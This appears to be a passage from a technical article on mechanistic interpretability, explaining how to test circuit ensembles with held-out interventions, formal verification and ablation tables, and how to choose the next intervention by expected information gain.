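An analyst can test an ensemble's predictions on the network of interest without knowing its true circuit. Before sampling, the analyst sets aside some interventions, such as all ablations of pairs of heads, and builds the posterior from the rest. The analyst then applies each held-out intervention to every sampled circuit to predict the result. Intervening on a part outside a circuit leaves that circuit's output unchanged. The ensemble's prediction is the average over the sampled circuits.

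The full network predicts every intervention perfectly, so the ensemble's circuits should be compared with others of similar size, such as draws from the prior and the single most probable circuit. If the ensemble predicts no better than the prior, its recurring edges have little predictive value. If the single circuit predicts as well as the ensemble, the other circuits don't improve predictions for these interventions. If results given a 90% probability occur only 60% of the time, the posterior is overconfident.

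The held-out results must not be used in the search. An analyst who looks at them, revises the prior and tests again is no longer making a prediction. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) addresses a related problem in ordinary circuit studies, where researchers scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses as results arrive. Its uncertainty measures remain valid no matter when the researchers stop.

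*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are sufficient and necessary. It also cites one study in which circuits did badly on prompts chosen to be difficult.

### Why new inputs are not enough

Two circuits can agree on every prompt and still describe different mechanisms, so holding out only prompts is easier than also holding out interventions, but it is not enough. In the small XOR networks described earlier, testing the circuits on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the normal range did not show which was best. Comparing their raw outputs as well as their final answers did not show this either.

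In the network trained without noise, some circuits were more accurate than the full network on noisy inputs. Training had placed few constraints on the network's behavior outside the four standard inputs, so differences on noisy inputs were weak evidence about how it computes XOR.

Even a proof that covers every input in a range does not settle which candidate circuit to choose. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* produces such proofs for small image-recognition networks. Its method joins a copy of the circuit to the full network so both receive the same image. A verification program tries to prove that their outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every image in a small neighbourhood. The circuit search removes a component only if the proof still holds without it.

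An ordinary search, which checks only sampled images, found circuits of similar size in less than a second, while the proofs took between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit on average. But on four data sets, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits from the ordinary search stayed within the tolerance throughout the neighbourhood, while all the circuits from the provable search did. A second version proves that a circuit keeps working for a range of replacement values in the ablated parts. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found using zero or average replacement values passed that test.

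Current verification programs cannot handle the largest models. They also cannot single out one circuit, because two different circuits can both be proved faithful. In the paper's toy example, a network combines its components by XOR and outputs the second of two binary inputs. One component copies the second input, and a circuit with only this component is right for every possible input. A circuit with two other components is also always right. One copies the first input and the other computes the XOR of both inputs, so the first input cancels out when their outputs are combined.

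### Ablating each path in turn

Interventions on individual components can separate circuits that agree on every input. The appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates the circuits of the two-path network by setting a path to 1, as described earlier. Ablating a path, which sets it to 0, also works. In this table, X is the input:

| Intervention | Network's output | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
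|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| A set to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| B set to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| B set to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Both set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating A leaves the behaviour intact, which contradicts {A}, and ablating B also leaves it intact, which contradicts {B}. Only {A, B} predicts both results. Setting A to 1, instead of ablating it, contradicts {B}. Ablating a path makes no difference when X is 0, and setting it to 1 makes none when X is already 1. Ablating both paths at once does not distinguish between the three circuits.

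The posterior changes accordingly. Suppose that, after the 1,000 ordinary queries, the analyst adds 20 queries with A ablated and then 20 with B ablated, keeping β at 1 and the input at 1 half the time:

| Circuit | Before | After ablating A | After ablating B as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 47.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| {B} | 47.6% | 90.9% | under 0.1% |
| {A, B} | 4.8% | 9.1% | 99.9% |

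The middle column shows that after one ablation, the posterior strongly favours {B}, which leaves out half of the mechanism. This happens because the prior makes a circuit ten times less probable for each extra path, and no result so far requires two paths. If the analyst had held out the ablation of B as a test, the ensemble would have assigned a 91% probability to the network failing whenever the input is 1. The network's correct answers would have exposed the mistake.

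### Choosing the next intervention

In the two-path network, the useful interventions are obvious. In a larger one, the analyst could let the ensemble suggest them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes choosing the queries that most reduce the uncertainty in the posterior, but reports no experiments on this. Statisticians call the quantity to maximise the expected information gain:

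expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the candidates, in bits. Before any ablation, the three circuits have an entropy of 1.23 bits. If the input is 1 and each result is decisive, the choices compare as follows:

| Next intervention | Gain at the start | Gain after ablating A |
|---|---|---|
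| None | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate A | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| Ablate B | 1.00 bit | 0.44 bits |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 |

An intervention tells us nothing about which circuit is right if every circuit predicts the same result. It is most informative when the ensemble is evenly divided over the result, so ablating either A or B alone is a good start. After ablating A, repeating that ablation would add no information, while ablating B would remove all the remaining uncertainty.

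For real circuits, the weights exp(−βnD) do not give the probability of each possible result, so the analyst would need an extra assumption to calculate the gain. A rough substitute is to choose the intervention on which the sampled circuits disagree most. With 100 circuits, ranking 1,000 possible interventions takes 100,000 circuit runs, while performing them all on the network takes 1,000 network runs. Ranking can still save work because the sampler must run every proposed circuit on each intervention in the data. With a million proposals, each unnecessary intervention adds a million circuit runs.

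The calculation cannot reveal a possibility that the ensemble omits. If the sampler had found only {A} and {B}, ablating A would leave {B} with a probability of almost 100%. Ablating B would then seem uninformative, even though it is the experiment that would show the answer to be wrong. Dormant backups create the same risk in GPT-2 small because they may have no visible effect until the name movers are ablated. The analyst should therefore choose some interventions at random or for reasons independent of the ensemble.
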